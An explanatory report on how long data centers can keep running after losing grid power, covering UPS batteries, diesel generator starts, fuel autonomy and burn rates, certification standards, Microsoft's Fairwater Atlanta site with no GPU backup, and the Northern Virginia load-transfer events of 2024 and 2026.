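# How long data centers can run after losing grid power

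## How a data center is powered when the grid fails

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. Nearly all data centers buy their electricity from the public grid. When the grid fails, most run on their own batteries for the first minutes and then on generators, which are usually diesel.

A data center with no backup stops within seconds of losing grid power, and one with only batteries lasts minutes. Sites with generators commonly store enough fuel for 12 to 48 hours. After that, they run only as long as tankers bring more fuel and mechanics keep the engines working. The 12-to-48-hour range, which is not based on a survey of tanks, comes from *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Europe's internet exchanges depend on the grid. *SPARC* uses 12 hours as the low figure because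 it was the only fuel reserve given in hours in the standards examined, and 48 hours as the high figure because it is the most that one large cloud operator states.

Almost all large data centers have backup generators, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026), a US advocacy group. At least one big new AI site is an exception. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) announced Fairwater, a site near Atlanta that relies on a very dependable grid connection and has no backup generators or batteries for its GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. Leaving them out cut costs and construction time. The statement covers only the GPUs, so the site's storage and network may still have backup. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the site's computing equipment at 321 MW, enough to matter in any total for AI data centers.

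AI models run in data centers, which depend on people to operate power plants and fuel trucks. How long data centers can run after losing grid power therefore determines how soon the models would start to go offline if power and fuel supplies stopped.

### From the utility line to the rack

NorthTown, a data center planned for San José, California, is a useful example because its developer had to describe the backup plant in detail to get approval. The California Energy Commission licenses generating plants above 50 MW, and it counts a data center's backup generators as such a plant. DayZen LLC's *NorthTown Backup Generating Facility SPPE Application* (2025) covers two buildings with eight halls of computers and 42 diesel generators. The application describes a design, so it shows only how the equipment should behave.

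Small data centers connect to the local distribution grid. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI sites above 100 MW connect to the high-voltage transmission grid. Either way, transformers step the voltage down, typically to 480 volts, before the power is distributed through the building.

Power next reaches the switchgear, the cabinets of breakers that route it. At NorthTown, each main switchboard has two incoming breakers, one from a utility transformer and one from a generator. The site changes its source of power at these breakers, and an interlock lets only one of them close at a time. After the switchboard, one branch feeds the cooling machinery and the other feeds the uninterruptible power supply, or UPS. The UPS consists of a converter that turns alternating current into direct current, a battery, and a second converter that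 turns it back. Power distribution units then carry the electricity from the UPS to the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers.

NorthTown would have 40 of these lines, each with one 3 MW generator and one 2 MW UPS, and five of them would serve each hall. The two remaining generators are smaller and supply offices and safety systems. Every server has two power cords, each connected to a different line. It draws equally from both, and draws all its power from one if the other goes dead.

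### What happens in a grid failure

Data center engineers treat the loss of grid power as an ordinary event. The Uptime Institute, an industry body that certifies data centers, publishes the Tier Standard, which classifies sites into four levels by how well they tolerate faults and maintenance. The standard treats a site's generators as the only reliable source of power and the grid as a cheaper alternative for everyday use. *Mission Related* (Traver, 2020), a set of slides from the same institute, uses "outage" to mean a loss of power to the computers, so a grid failure alone does not count as one.

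When the incoming voltage disappears or drops too far, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) powers the computers from its battery. A power engineer writing in Power Magazine describes a switch that acts within a fraction of a cycle, or less than a sixtieth of a second on the US grid. The generators receive a start signal while the computers keep running.

At NorthTown, an engine would need about ten seconds to reach the right voltage and frequency. The controller opens the utility breaker, waits for confirmation that the generator has started, and closes the generator breaker. The batteries carry the load during the gap between the two sources, which lasts about 15 seconds. Even at the end of their life, they can carry the full load for at least five minutes, so a normal start uses about a twentieth of that time. However, Google Cloud (2026) reported that a controller fault at one of its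 London zones kept the emergency generators from taking the load, and the batteries carried it until they were empty.

Once the generators are carrying the load, the batteries recharge and the cooling machinery restarts. From then on, fuel limits how long the site can run. Many sites keep most of their fuel in a bulk tank and pump it to small "day tanks" beside the engines. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *The nine major steps of designing generator fuel systems* recommends pumps that can move fuel two to four times as fast as the engines burn it at peak, so that the pumps run now and then instead of continuously. Other sites store fuel at each generator. The engine maker Caterpillar lists base tanks, which sit directly under the generator, as an option, and NorthTown's design similarly gives each 3 MW generator up to 6,500 gallons in its own enclosure.

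A generator can stop even with plenty of fuel in its tanks if the fuel doesn't reach the engine. In June 2020, Google was running part of a cluster in the eastern United States on generators during planned work at a substation. A fuel supply problem stopped the generators, and that part of the cluster shut down. Google Cloud (2020) reported that staff took about an hour from the first alert to find a workaround and begin restoring the generators. Grid power returned minutes later.

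If the grid stays down, tanker trucks have to refill the bulk tanks or, at NorthTown, the tanks beside the engines. NorthTown would use trucks that carry up to 17,500 gallons, so filling its 234,000 gallons of storage from empty would take 14 of them. Operators try to arrange deliveries in advance, and Microsoft's *Datacenter architecture and infrastructure* mentions contracts with local vendors for emergency fuel.

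When grid power returns, the site often doesn't switch back immediately. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) gives the generators' minimum run time as about 20 to 30 minutes, so a disturbance that lasts a fraction of a second can leave a site on diesel for half an hour. When the site does switch back, the UPS again covers the gap, which is less than five seconds at NorthTown.

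On 22 July 2026, a single 230-kilovolt line failed in Northern Virginia. The grid's protection disconnected it correctly, but data centers drawing about 3,800 MW still switched to backup power, according to the regional grid operator PJM. The first group to switch raised the voltage on the grid, which caused a second group to follow. This is fairly good evidence that a large fleet can switch to backup within moments, although PJM measured the load that left the grid rather than how many computers stayed up, and the event did not test fuel supplies.

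### Cooling and networking

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a hall with power but no cooling gets hotter until the machines have to stop. The batteries at NorthTown power only the computers, so the cooling stays off until the generators can power it. This is harmless if the cooling restarts promptly.

On 15 July 2026, a three-millisecond dip in grid voltage disrupted power and cooling at a data center in the Netherlands that hosts Google services. Google Cloud (2026) found that a backup unit on one of the building's two power feeds failed after the dip. Two of the three affected rows of machines switched to the other feed, and the third lost power. The chiller controller also went offline during the dip and sent no restart signal to the chilled-water pumps. With no water flowing, the chillers shut down even though they still had power, and the redundant cooling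 was unavailable because of construction work. About two hours after the dip, the hall reached 44°C, past the safe limit for the machines, and engineers shut down the servers and network switches they could still reach. Some customers had no service until the next morning.

Backup power therefore has to reach the chillers, pumps and fans, as well as the small controllers that run them. The facility's staff put a portable UPS on the chiller controllers as a stopgap. Some designs dedicate generators to such loads. The California Energy Commission lists 40 generators for the data center itself at CA3, a 96 MW site in Santa Clara, and four more for redundant cooling equipment and building services. The Uptime Institute's top Tier requires cooling to stay stable while the machinery restarts.

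Network equipment inside the building needs the same power and cooling as the servers. Much of the traffic also passes through internet exchange points outside the building, where networks exchange data. Shreedhar and colleagues point out that these exchange points are in buildings with limited backup fuel, often on the same regional grid as the data center. If they lose power, users could be unable to reach a data center that still has plenty of fuel and is running.

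### Autonomy, load and spare machines

Autonomy is how long a site can run at a stated load on what it has stored, with no grid power and no deliveries. The load matters because engines burn more fuel when they produce more power, so switching off half the servers makes the same fuel last longer.

The load in question is usually the design load, the power draw that a site's designers planned for. At NorthTown it is 97.3 MW: 72 MW for the computers, about 22 MW for cooling and 3 MW for the rest of the buildings. That figure assumes full halls at the hottest temperature of the past 20 years, a combination DayZen LLC calls extremely unlikely. Tenants seldom use all the power they lease, so the developer expects a fully leased site to reach about 88 MW. The stored fuel covers more than 24 hours at the design load. If fuel use fell in proportion to the load, the fuel would last about a tenth longer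 at 88 MW.

Weather also affects how long the fuel lasts, because it changes how much power the cooling needs. Engineers track this with power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is total site power divided by the power that reaches the computers. On the worst day, NorthTown's design calls for 97.3 MW in total to run 72 MW of computing, a PUE of about 1.35. The developer expects a yearly average nearer 1.12. At that ratio, the same computing would need only about 81 MW from the generators, and the fuel would last correspondingly longer.

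None of this depends on how many spare generators a site has. Engineers write N for the number of generators that the design load requires. N+1 adds a spare, so that one can fail or be serviced. Each hall at NorthTown needs four 3 MW generators and would have five. In a grid failure, all five start and share the load, each at no more than about 80 percent of its rating. If one breaks down, the other four take over its share.

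The fifth generator protects against a breakdown but adds no fuel beyond what is in its own tank. The Tier Standard requires the same 12 hours of fuel at every level, as Shreedhar and colleagues explain, and its higher levels add spare components and power paths instead of more fuel. The trade magazine Mission Critical reported the requirement as 12 hours "at 'N' capacity", so the hours are again tied to a load. A site can therefore have plenty of spare generators and only half a day of fuel, while a site with a week of fuel and no spare generator can lose power to part of its load on the first day if one breaks down.

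Each engine at NorthTown has its own tank, so a generator failure could also make up to 6,500 gallons of fuel unusable unless someone pumps it to another tank. Without that transfer, the hall would have to supply the same load from four tanks instead of five, with a fifth less fuel. Engines that draw on a shared bulk tank avoid this problem.

### The steps of the estimate

Estimating how long data centers would last takes seven steps, the first five for a single site:

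1. Find out what backup the site has, if any.
2. Check whether the site would get through the first fifteen minutes, when the batteries have to last until the generators take over.
3. Divide the usable fuel by the burn rate at the expected load.
4. Work out how long the generators can run before wear or maintenance stops them, and take the shorter of the two times.
5. Add the fuel that suppliers could realistically deliver during the outage.
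6. Compare the result with real outages, from blackouts of a few hours to failures that lasted months.
7. Extend the estimate to the whole fleet, including AI halls without backup, to see how much computing would continue if grid power or fuel deliveries stopped.

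## Finding out what backup a site has

An outsider can rarely learn everything about a site's backup from one document. A certificate may set a minimum number of hours of fuel, an air permit gives the number and size of the generators, and a planning file may show which part of the site each generator serves. That last detail is especially important for AI sites, because a site can have generators that don't power its GPUs.

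### Standards and certificates

An Uptime Institute Tier certificate at any level indicates at least 12 hours of fuel at the design load. Mission Critical reported that a committee of 29 data center owners arrived at the figure while discussing Tier I, the lowest level. The figure also applies to the higher Tiers because each Tier includes the requirements of those below it.

A Tier label is weaker evidence if it is based only on design documents. The Uptime Institute certifies those documents first and the finished building later, when its consultants visit and watch tests. On almost every visit, they find that something has changed since the design review and that some system no longer meets the Tier. Design certificates awarded since 2014 also expire after two years, so the certificate for the constructed facility is the one to look for. Labels such as "Tier III plus" are marketing terms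 with no meaning in the standard.

The European standard, EN 50600, sorts sites into four classes by redundancy and doesn't specify how many hours of backup they need. The draft of its next edition on power supply, CENELEC's *prEN 50600-2-2* (2026), calls for fuel storage that suits the operator's planned replenishment agreement, so a site with a contract for quick deliveries could presumably comply with a small tank. A Class 1 site needs only one source of power and may have no generator. The draft also doesn't count a second feed from the same grid as an independent supply, even if an operator advertises two grid connections.

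Some certifiers set their own minimums for backup fuel. TÜV NORD's *Trusted Site Infrastructure* (2024), the criteria of a German certification company, requires a supply contract and enough fuel to run at full load for at least 24 hours at Level 2 and 48 hours at Levels 3 and 4. Level 4 also requires separate tank systems, each able to hold the full required supply, so a site that kept two of them full could have 96 hours. A Level 1 site can have a contract for a mobile generator instead of its own, as long as its batteries last long enough to shut the computers down properly.

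TÜV NORD can issue an EN 50600 certificate based on these criteria, with some additions. It also has a separate catalog for EN 50600 alone, in which Shreedhar and colleagues found no specified hours of fuel. An EN 50600 certificate from TÜV NORD may therefore imply 48 hours of fuel or no particular amount, depending on the catalog used.

German law sets another minimum for data centers that count as critical infrastructure, which include IT providers with at least 3.5 MW of contracted computing capacity. KPMG Law's *Data centers* (2025) gives the minimum as 24 hours of generator power, and often 48 or 72 hours where a site needs more protection. This is a law firm's summary, and those hours could include time running on fuel delivered by truck during the outage.

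Under the 96-hour rule, a US hospital must plan how it would sustain itself for up to 96 hours, but it doesn't have to store 96 hours of fuel, according to *Emergency Generator*, guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. The plan can rely on agreements with suppliers, or on switching off less important loads to make the fuel last.

### Operators' statements

Microsoft's *Fuel safety and sustainability are core to continuous delivery*, a 2022 fact sheet, states that its data centers store enough fuel to run their generators for up to 48 hours. This is a company-wide maximum with no load specified, so a particular site could have much less. Each generator also has its own tank, so if one breaks, the others might not be able to use its fuel, as at NorthTown. The generators run for less than three hours a year, only to check that they work, so routine operation gives little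 evidence that a site could last two days.

The trade press gives a wider range. Consulting-Specifying Engineer describes 24 hours or more without refueling as typical for data centers. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, reported that diesel generators can run for up to 96 hours on stored fuel, but named no site with that much fuel. For a large site with no better evidence, 24 to 48 hours is a reasonable guess. For a site known only to have a Tier certificate, 12 hours is a safer guess.

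Backup can differ between halls in the same building. Some landlords have saved money by housing part of their tenants' equipment with no generator or UPS. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Plans to Stop Using Diesel Generators by 2030* names Digital Realty, Vantage and CyrusOne among the companies that have adopted versions of this approach. For a leased hall, the tenant's contract is therefore better evidence than a figure for the whole building.

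A company's long-term plans are poor evidence of what backup a site has today. Microsoft applied to add five diesel generators at a data center in Quincy, Washington, and later that year announced that it aimed to stop using diesel by 2030. The new generators would bring the total there to 40, according to Data Center Frontier.

### Permits, tanks and planning files

Diesel engines pollute the air, so US operators generally need a permit to install large ones. The permits show how many generators a site may have and how big they are. An Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, for example, has 93 generators of 2.5 MW each, according to Latitude Media. Together they could produce about 232 MW, but the load they can reliably carry depends on how many are spares. They can carry about 186 MW if one in five is a spare, as at NorthTown, or about 116 MW if half are spares.

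Permits also give regional totals. By the end of 2025, Virginia had permitted more than 10,500 data center generators with a total capacity of 27 GW, or about 2.6 MW each. Latitude Media took these figures from the Better Data Center Project, a policy organization. Operators may not have installed every generator yet, and the total includes spares, so these generators could support at most 27 GW of load.

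An air permit doesn't show how much fuel is on site. Limits on running hours are about pollution, so a site permitted to run its generators for hundreds of hours a year may not store enough fuel to do so. Microsoft, for example, gets permits for the worst case even though its generators barely run.

The word "Tier" in a permit can also mislead. The US Environmental Protection Agency classifies engines as Tier 2 or Tier 4 by their emissions, and these categories are unrelated to the Uptime Institute's Tiers. More than 70 percent of the permitted diesel capacity in Virginia is Tier 2 for emissions, which is bad for air quality but doesn't affect how long the sites can run.

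Where local rules require tank registrations, they can help in estimating how much fuel a site has. They list a tank's rated capacity, which is more than the engines can draw and may be much more than the tank holds on a given day. A register may also omit some tanks. For example, one that covers only underground tanks would leave out all the fuel at NorthTown, where the tanks are in the generator enclosures.

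Planning files tend to be the most useful documents because they can connect generators and fuel to particular loads. NorthTown's application does this for each hall. CA3 in Santa Clara has 44 generators, but four of them serve equipment other than the computers, so the total alone would overstate the computers' backup.

However, planning files describe what a developer intends to build, so it helps to check them against what is there. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* did this for Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, where the company put AI chips in large tents. City permits showed that work on five tents began between April and June 2026, and satellite images confirmed that all five were up. Generators often stand in rows outside the building, so researchers could count them in satellite images too.

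News reports sometimes describe the backup in use. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) covered a small off-grid site in Virginia whose gas turbines went down for 24 hours. The site ran on diesel generators instead, and residents complained of noise and burning lungs. A day on diesel is better evidence than a permit that the generators work, but it doesn't show how much fuel the site stores, because trucks may have refilled the tanks. Data centers also sometimes run generators when the grid hasn't failed. Latitude Media reported that data centers in Virginia ran some of theirs to relieve the grid during a heatwave in June 2025.

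### Fairwater Atlanta

Fairwater Atlanta is the clearest known case of a large AI site whose GPUs have no backup. Microsoft left out the generators, the UPS and the second power feed to each GPU server. The site has some energy storage, but it is meant to smooth the rapid power swings that large training jobs cause.

Microsoft describes the site as capable of "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means 99.99 percent availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year on average, while three nines means 99.9 percent, or almost nine hours. In other words, Microsoft expects the good grid connection to make the site as reliable as a more expensive design.

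An average like this doesn't limit how long a single outage can last. A site that lost power only once a century, for three and a half days, would still average four nines. The Uptime Institute removed estimates of yearly downtime from its standard in 2009, and it warns that the idea of a "100-year storm" can hide the possibility of several in one year. If the grid around Atlanta failed for a week, the GPUs at Fairwater would stop almost at once and stay off all week.

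Estimates of how much computing this would affect vary. *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) attributes an estimate of 304,279 GPUs and 636 MW to Epoch AI. Epoch's own page about the site lists 321 MW of computing equipment, about half as much. Microsoft's racks draw about 140 kW and hold up to 72 GPUs, so 304,279 GPUs would need about 590 MW before cooling. This is consistent with the 636 MW figure, and the 321 MW figure may cover only part of the site. Microsoft has published neither a GPU count nor a power figure.

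Cost is only part of the reason for leaving out generators. Latitude Media cites a National Renewable Energy Laboratory figure of roughly $1,000 per kilowatt, so generators for 636 MW would cost about $640 million before any spares. Cleanview estimates that the chips in Meta's tents cost about $60,000 each. If Microsoft paid a similar price, its GPUs cost around $18 billion, and generators would have added only 3 or 4 percent to that.

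The time saved may have been worth more. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of powering AI sites across the United States and found that how soon a site gets power matters more to the choice than the price of the energy, because expensive chips sit idle until then. The study didn't examine leaving out backup, but the same reasoning applies if generators would delay the opening.

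Microsoft can also move some AI work between Fairwater and its other data centers over a dedicated network. This makes a local power failure less disruptive, but it would help much less in a blackout that also affected the other sites.

If the storage and network equipment at Fairwater have batteries and generators, the site could protect its data and stay reachable during a blackout while its GPUs did no work. Yahoo began exploring this kind of partial backup in 2010, mainly for network equipment, according to Data Center Frontier.

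An estimate of how much AI computing would continue should treat GPU halls separately from the rest of a site. The GPU halls at Fairwater Atlanta can't run without grid power, even if an air permit lists some generators. At other sites, generator capacity far below the total load may mean that the GPU halls have no backup. If a 600 MW site had permits for only 20 MW of generators, those generators would probably serve storage, network and safety equipment.

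### Other AI sites

Fairwater Atlanta appears unusual. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes diesel as the typical backup for AI sites, and Newkirk and colleagues include diesel backup in their models of both grid-connected and gas-powered sites. But an operator could leave out backup for its GPUs without announcing it. Microsoft's statement about power covers only Atlanta, so it doesn't tell us whether the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, has generators for its GPUs.

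Sites with their own gas turbines need a different check. Epoch AI describes the plan for Stargate Abilene, a Texas site built for OpenAI, as starting on gas power generated on site and connecting to the grid later. Such a site could run through a grid failure only while the pipeline keeps delivering gas, so its autonomy depends on what it stores, such as diesel for backup generators. The same is true of sites with fuel cells that run on pipeline gas. Equinix has installed about 40 MW of fuel cells at 12 data centers, according to Data Center Frontier.

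A data center with on-site power can still have long outages, because equipment can fail. Axios wrote that the Abilene site had reportedly gone offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, but this doesn't show that the site lacks generators.

Large batteries could replace diesel at some sites. Microsoft's 2022 fact sheet lists all-battery backup for long outages among the company's experiments. Newkirk and colleagues model AI sites that run on solar panels and batteries instead of the grid, using battery packs that can each deliver 60 MW for four hours. For backup alone, diesel has the advantage in cost and running time. A four-hour battery costs about $1,300 per kilowatt, according to Latitude Media, about 30 percent more than a diesel generator that can run for a day or longer on its stored fuel.

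To work out how long a battery can run a site, an outsider needs to know its energy in megawatt-hours as well as its power in megawatts. If the battery can deliver enough power for the site's load, its running time in hours is its energy divided by that load. Two of the packs in the study would hold 480 MWh and could carry NorthTown's design load of 97.3 MW for about five hours.

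## Getting through the first fifteen minutes

Stored fuel is useful only if the site can switch to its generators. Enough generators have to start before the UPS runs out, and the cooling has to restart before the machines overheat. Halls without a UPS, such as the GPU halls at Fairwater Atlanta, stop immediately.

### How long a UPS lasts

Shreedhar and colleagues give a runtime of 5 to 10 minutes for battery systems, and at most 15. A diesel rotary UPS lasts only 10 to 30 seconds. It uses a flywheel instead of a battery, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. The flywheel keeps the electricity flowing while a clutch system starts and connects a diesel engine.

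Some sites put small batteries in the racks instead of using large central units. Cheerla and Yogarathnam put the runtime of these rack batteries at tens of seconds, about as long as a flywheel. Mohammadi and colleagues describe large site batteries that can run a data center for one to four hours. These typically take a few seconds to pick up the full load, so the site still needs a UPS to cover the gap.

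A Tier certificate doesn't help here, because the Tier Standard leaves the UPS runtime to the operator.

Operators keep these times short mainly because a working generator starts in seconds. NorthTown's 40 UPS units, at 2 MW each, need about 6.7 MWh of usable storage to run at full power for their five-minute minimum, and would need 80 MWh to run for an hour. Mohammadi and colleagues note that oversized batteries cost more, take up more space and need more cooling, and that UPS batteries sit idle for more than 99 percent of their lives.

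Longer battery runtime might not keep the site running, because batteries like NorthTown's don't power the cooling. Faults that staff can't fix in five minutes can also take much longer than that. Google's fuel problem in June 2020, for example, took about an hour to work around.

Reducing the load is a cheaper way to gain time. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training site's power can fall to 20 or 25 percent of its peak within seconds when the GPUs go idle. If a site paused its training jobs as soon as the grid failed, a five-minute battery could last 20 minutes or more. The pause would have to be automatic, because staff would spend much of the five minutes working out what had gone wrong.

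After a failure, the battery also needs time to recharge. Mohammadi and colleagues give a typical recharging limit of 20 to 25 percent of the UPS's rated power, for units that can also support the grid. At that rate, an empty battery that normally lasts five minutes needs at least 20 minutes to recharge. If a generator stops during that time, the site has less than its usual five minutes to recover.

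### Starting the generators

The UPS reacts first. With typical settings, it stops drawing from the grid once the voltage has been below half its normal level for three milliseconds, according to a presentation by Schneider Electric, which makes these systems, at a conference held by NERC (2026). Generator controllers usually wait longer before starting an engine, since most grid faults clear in a fraction of a second.

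An electric starter motor, with its own battery, then turns the engine until the fuel ignites, which is called cranking. The engine speeds up, the alternator builds up voltage, and the controller checks that the voltage and frequency are right. At NorthTown this would take about ten seconds.

If the engine doesn't start, the controller typically rests the starter and tries again, then gives up after a set number of attempts. Three 15-second attempts with 15-second rests between them take 75 seconds. A five-minute battery leaves time for all three, but a 30-second flywheel would run out by the time the second attempt began.

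Generators that feed a shared set of conductors also have to synchronize. The first one connects while the conductors are dead, and each of the others must match the voltage, frequency and phase already on them before its breaker closes. Closing a breaker at the wrong moment can damage the generators. NorthTown would avoid this step when the grid fails, because each of its main generators feeds a separate switchboard.

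Finally, the generators take the load in steps. A large load arriving suddenly slows an engine, and if the engine slows too much, its protection shuts it down. Controllers therefore connect equipment in blocks, and a UPS can transfer its load gradually. Schneider's typical setting for returning to the grid is a tenth of full power per second, which takes ten seconds, but the slowest setting in its table takes about five minutes. If a UPS transferred its load to a generator that slowly, its battery would supply half the energy during the transfer, using two and a half minutes of its full-load runtime.

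### Common failures

How soon the servers go down after the grid fails is a good clue to what went wrong:

- If a UPS module fails, the servers that depend on it go down with the grid, even if the generators are running ten seconds later. Servers with a second cord on a working line should stay up.
- If a starter battery is weak, the engine turns slowly or not at all. The servers run normally until the UPS is empty, then go down.
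- If a transfer breaker or its controls fail, the servers also go down when the UPS runs out, but the engines are running with no load on them.
- If an engine can't handle the load, it starts normally, takes over, slows down and trips. The UPS then goes back to its battery, which may not have recharged.

The failure at Google Cloud's London zone was in the controls, so more fuel or a spare engine wouldn't have helped.

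In July 2026, a backup unit failed at a data center in the Netherlands, and one row of machines lost power even though the building had a second feed. A second feed protects a server only if the switch to it also works.

### The chance that enough generators start

If each generator fails to start with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance that at least *m* of *n* generators start is:

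P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*k* × *p*^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = *m* to *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* generators out of *n*. Newkirk and colleagues use this kind of model for breakdowns at gas plants that power AI sites. For the diesel backup, they instead require one spare generator.

Each hall at NorthTown needs four of its five generators to carry its design load. Suppose, for illustration, that each generator has a 1 percent chance of failing to start. All five would then start 95.1 percent of the time and exactly four would start 4.8 percent of the time, so the hall would have too few generators in about one grid failure in a thousand.

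The table shows how the chance of having too few generators changes with the assumed rate.

| Chance that one generator fails to start | One hall with four generators, all needed | One hall with five generators, four needed | At least one of eight halls with five generators each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 2.3% | 16.7% |

Maintenance matters even more when a hall has one spare generator. The hall then lacks enough power only if two engines fail together, so halving the failure rate cuts that risk to about a quarter. An operator's test log is the best source for the failure rate at a particular site. Monthly tests of 40 generators would give 480 starts a year, with about 5 failures expected at a rate of 1 percent and 24 at a rate of 5 percent.

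Three engines have enough capacity for a hall drawing less than three quarters of its design load. At a 1 percent failure rate, the chance that fewer than three work is about one in 100,000. A server would still lose power if both its cords led to lines with failed generators.

This calculation's weak point is that it assumes engines fail independently. Engines at one site may share a control design, a maintenance crew and a fuel supplier, so one mistake can stop several at once. If a shared fault had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping all five engines, it would roughly double the hall's risk at the 1 percent failure rate. Adding more spares of the same kind wouldn't reduce that extra risk.

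Independent start failures have little effect across a whole fleet. Even at the 5 percent failure rate, only about 2 percent of halls with one spare would be short of generators, and some of those could keep part of their load running. There is a separate risk that an engine starts but breaks down hours later.

### The cooling gap

Cooling usually stops at least until the generators start, and chillers may need several more minutes to return to full output. The hall in the Dutch incident took about two hours to overheat, so staff had some time to respond. A dense, liquid-cooled rack allows much less time.

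One Vera Rubin NVL72, a recent Nvidia rack for AI, draws 190 to 230 kW, according to Mughees and colleagues. Liquid has to carry away most of the resulting heat. Warming a liter of water by 1°C takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so if the pumps stopped with 20 liters of water in the rack, 210 kW would warm that water by about 2.5°C per second, or 30°C in 12 seconds. This is a rough estimate based on an assumed volume of water. Metal parts would absorb some of the heat, but the chips would warm faster than the average because they produce it.

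The chips can also delay overheating by slowing down. *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (Xie, Cui and Wierman, 2025) describes hardware controls that reduce processors' power use within milliseconds. A chip that still gets too hot normally shuts itself off.

The pumps that move liquid through the racks therefore need UPS power even if the chillers don't have it. Pumps use far less power than chillers, so this takes little extra battery capacity. With the pumps running, all the water in the cooling loop can absorb heat. For a 210 kW rack, each 100 liters of water adds about 20 seconds before the water warms by 10°C.

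A tank of chilled water adds more time. NorthTown's halls would average 9 MW of computing each. If the water could warm by 10°C before it became too hot to use, a hall of that size would need about 64,000 liters (17,000 gallons) to run for five minutes without chillers. Xie and colleagues also count the heat that servers and the building can absorb, although this helps less when most of the heat goes straight into liquid.

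Whether a dense AI hall can get through the first minutes of an outage depends on the UPS runtime, whether the UPS also powers the coolant pumps and their controllers, and how much cold water is in the loop. If coolant stops flowing within the first minute, a five-minute battery can't keep a rack running for the full five minutes.

### The Virginia load transfers

The best evidence of how data centers behave when many of them switch to backup power at once comes from Northern Virginia. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, and the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

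About 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid, though the utility's equipment disconnected none of it. NERC found that about 1,260 MW left at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and didn't return for hours. Many sites count voltage dips, and a typical setting moves the load to backup after three dips within a minute. The site then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand.

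The event of 22 July 2026 was much larger. Dominion, the local utility, found that part of a conductor had pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the connection overheat. According to the timeline in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a first group of data centers drawing 2,970 MW left the grid 24 seconds after the line first opened, and another 1,099 MW left about a minute later, after the voltage had risen. Together these slightly exceed the net drop of about 3,800 MW, possibly because some load had already come back.

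The lost load was about 22 percent of the power in use in Dominion's area. The two clusters of data centers involved have a combined maximum load of about 6,430 MW. If nearly all the lost load was in those clusters, at least 60 percent of what they were drawing must have switched off grid power. Customers moved the load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

These events are good evidence that the UPS stage works at scale. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Power Magazine, 2026), by an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes such a transfer as a clean success inside the building, where the computers keep running without dropping a transaction. Grid measurements alone can't confirm this, but for the 2024 event NERC spoke with the data center owners and determined that they had moved their loads to backup systems.

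The evidence that generators start reliably is weaker, especially for 2026. Batteries last 15 minutes at most, so any site that kept computing off the grid for hours in 2024 must have had working generators. But some of the sites that returned within half an hour in 2026 could have run on batteries alone. The wider grid also stayed up in both events, so a site whose generators didn't start could have reconnected before its batteries ran out, which it couldn't do in a blackout.

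Neither event can have used much fuel. Half an hour at full load uses about 4 percent of a 12-hour supply, and even a few hours would leave most of it.

Transfers like these may also become rarer. PJM (2026) called them "unsustainable" and proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through faults that the grid clears normally. The rules would make the grid more stable but leave fewer chances to see how thousands of backup systems perform together.

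## Calculating how many hours the fuel on site lasts

Once the generators have taken over, one division gives a site's autonomy:

autonomy (hours) = usable fuel (liters) ÷ burn rate at the actual load (liters per hour)

Usable fuel is the tanks' rated capacity minus both the space that was empty when the grid failed and the fuel the engines can't draw. The rated capacity often appears in a planning file or a tank register.

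The actual load is the total power the generators have to supply, including power for cooling. The operator's meters give the best figure. An outsider can estimate the load by multiplying the power that the computers draw by the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE).

The burn rate depends on the engine and its load. Manufacturers' data sheets normally list the rate at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of rated output.

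### Burn rates

A large diesel generator at full load burns about 262 liters (69 gallons) for each megawatt-hour it produces, according to the cost model in *Diesel Generators*, a chapter of an online book. The chapter also gives a range of 250 to 300 liters, depending on the engine and its load.

The figure is consistent with the energy content of diesel. A liter holds about 10 kWh of heat, so an engine that converts 38 percent of it into electricity produces 3.8 kWh per liter, or burns 0.26 liters per kWh. According to the chapter, efficiency is typically 30 to 40 percent, and large new engines are near the top of that range. An engine at 30 percent would burn about a quarter more fuel than one at 38 percent for the same output.

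Engines burn fuel even when they supply no power, because they have to overcome friction and drive their own pumps and fans. Above that minimum, fuel use rises with output in nearly a straight line. The table applies this to a 3 MW generator that burns 262 liters per MWh at full load. It assumes that the engine burns a tenth of its full-load fuel when running at normal speed with no load. That is realistic for engines of this size, but the figures on a particular model's data sheet are better if available.

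| Load on a 3 MW generator | Output | Fuel per hour | Fuel per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 MW | 786 liters | 262 liters |
| 75% | 2.25 MW | 609 liters | 271 liters |
| 50% | 1.5 MW | 432 liters | 288 liters |
| 25% | 0.75 MW | 256 liters | 341 liters |
| 10% | 0.3 MW | 149 liters | 498 liters |

Fuel use per MWh hardly changes between 75 and 100 percent load, so a single burn rate is good enough for a site running normally. At 25 percent load the engine burns 30 percent more fuel per MWh, and at 10 percent load it burns almost twice as much.

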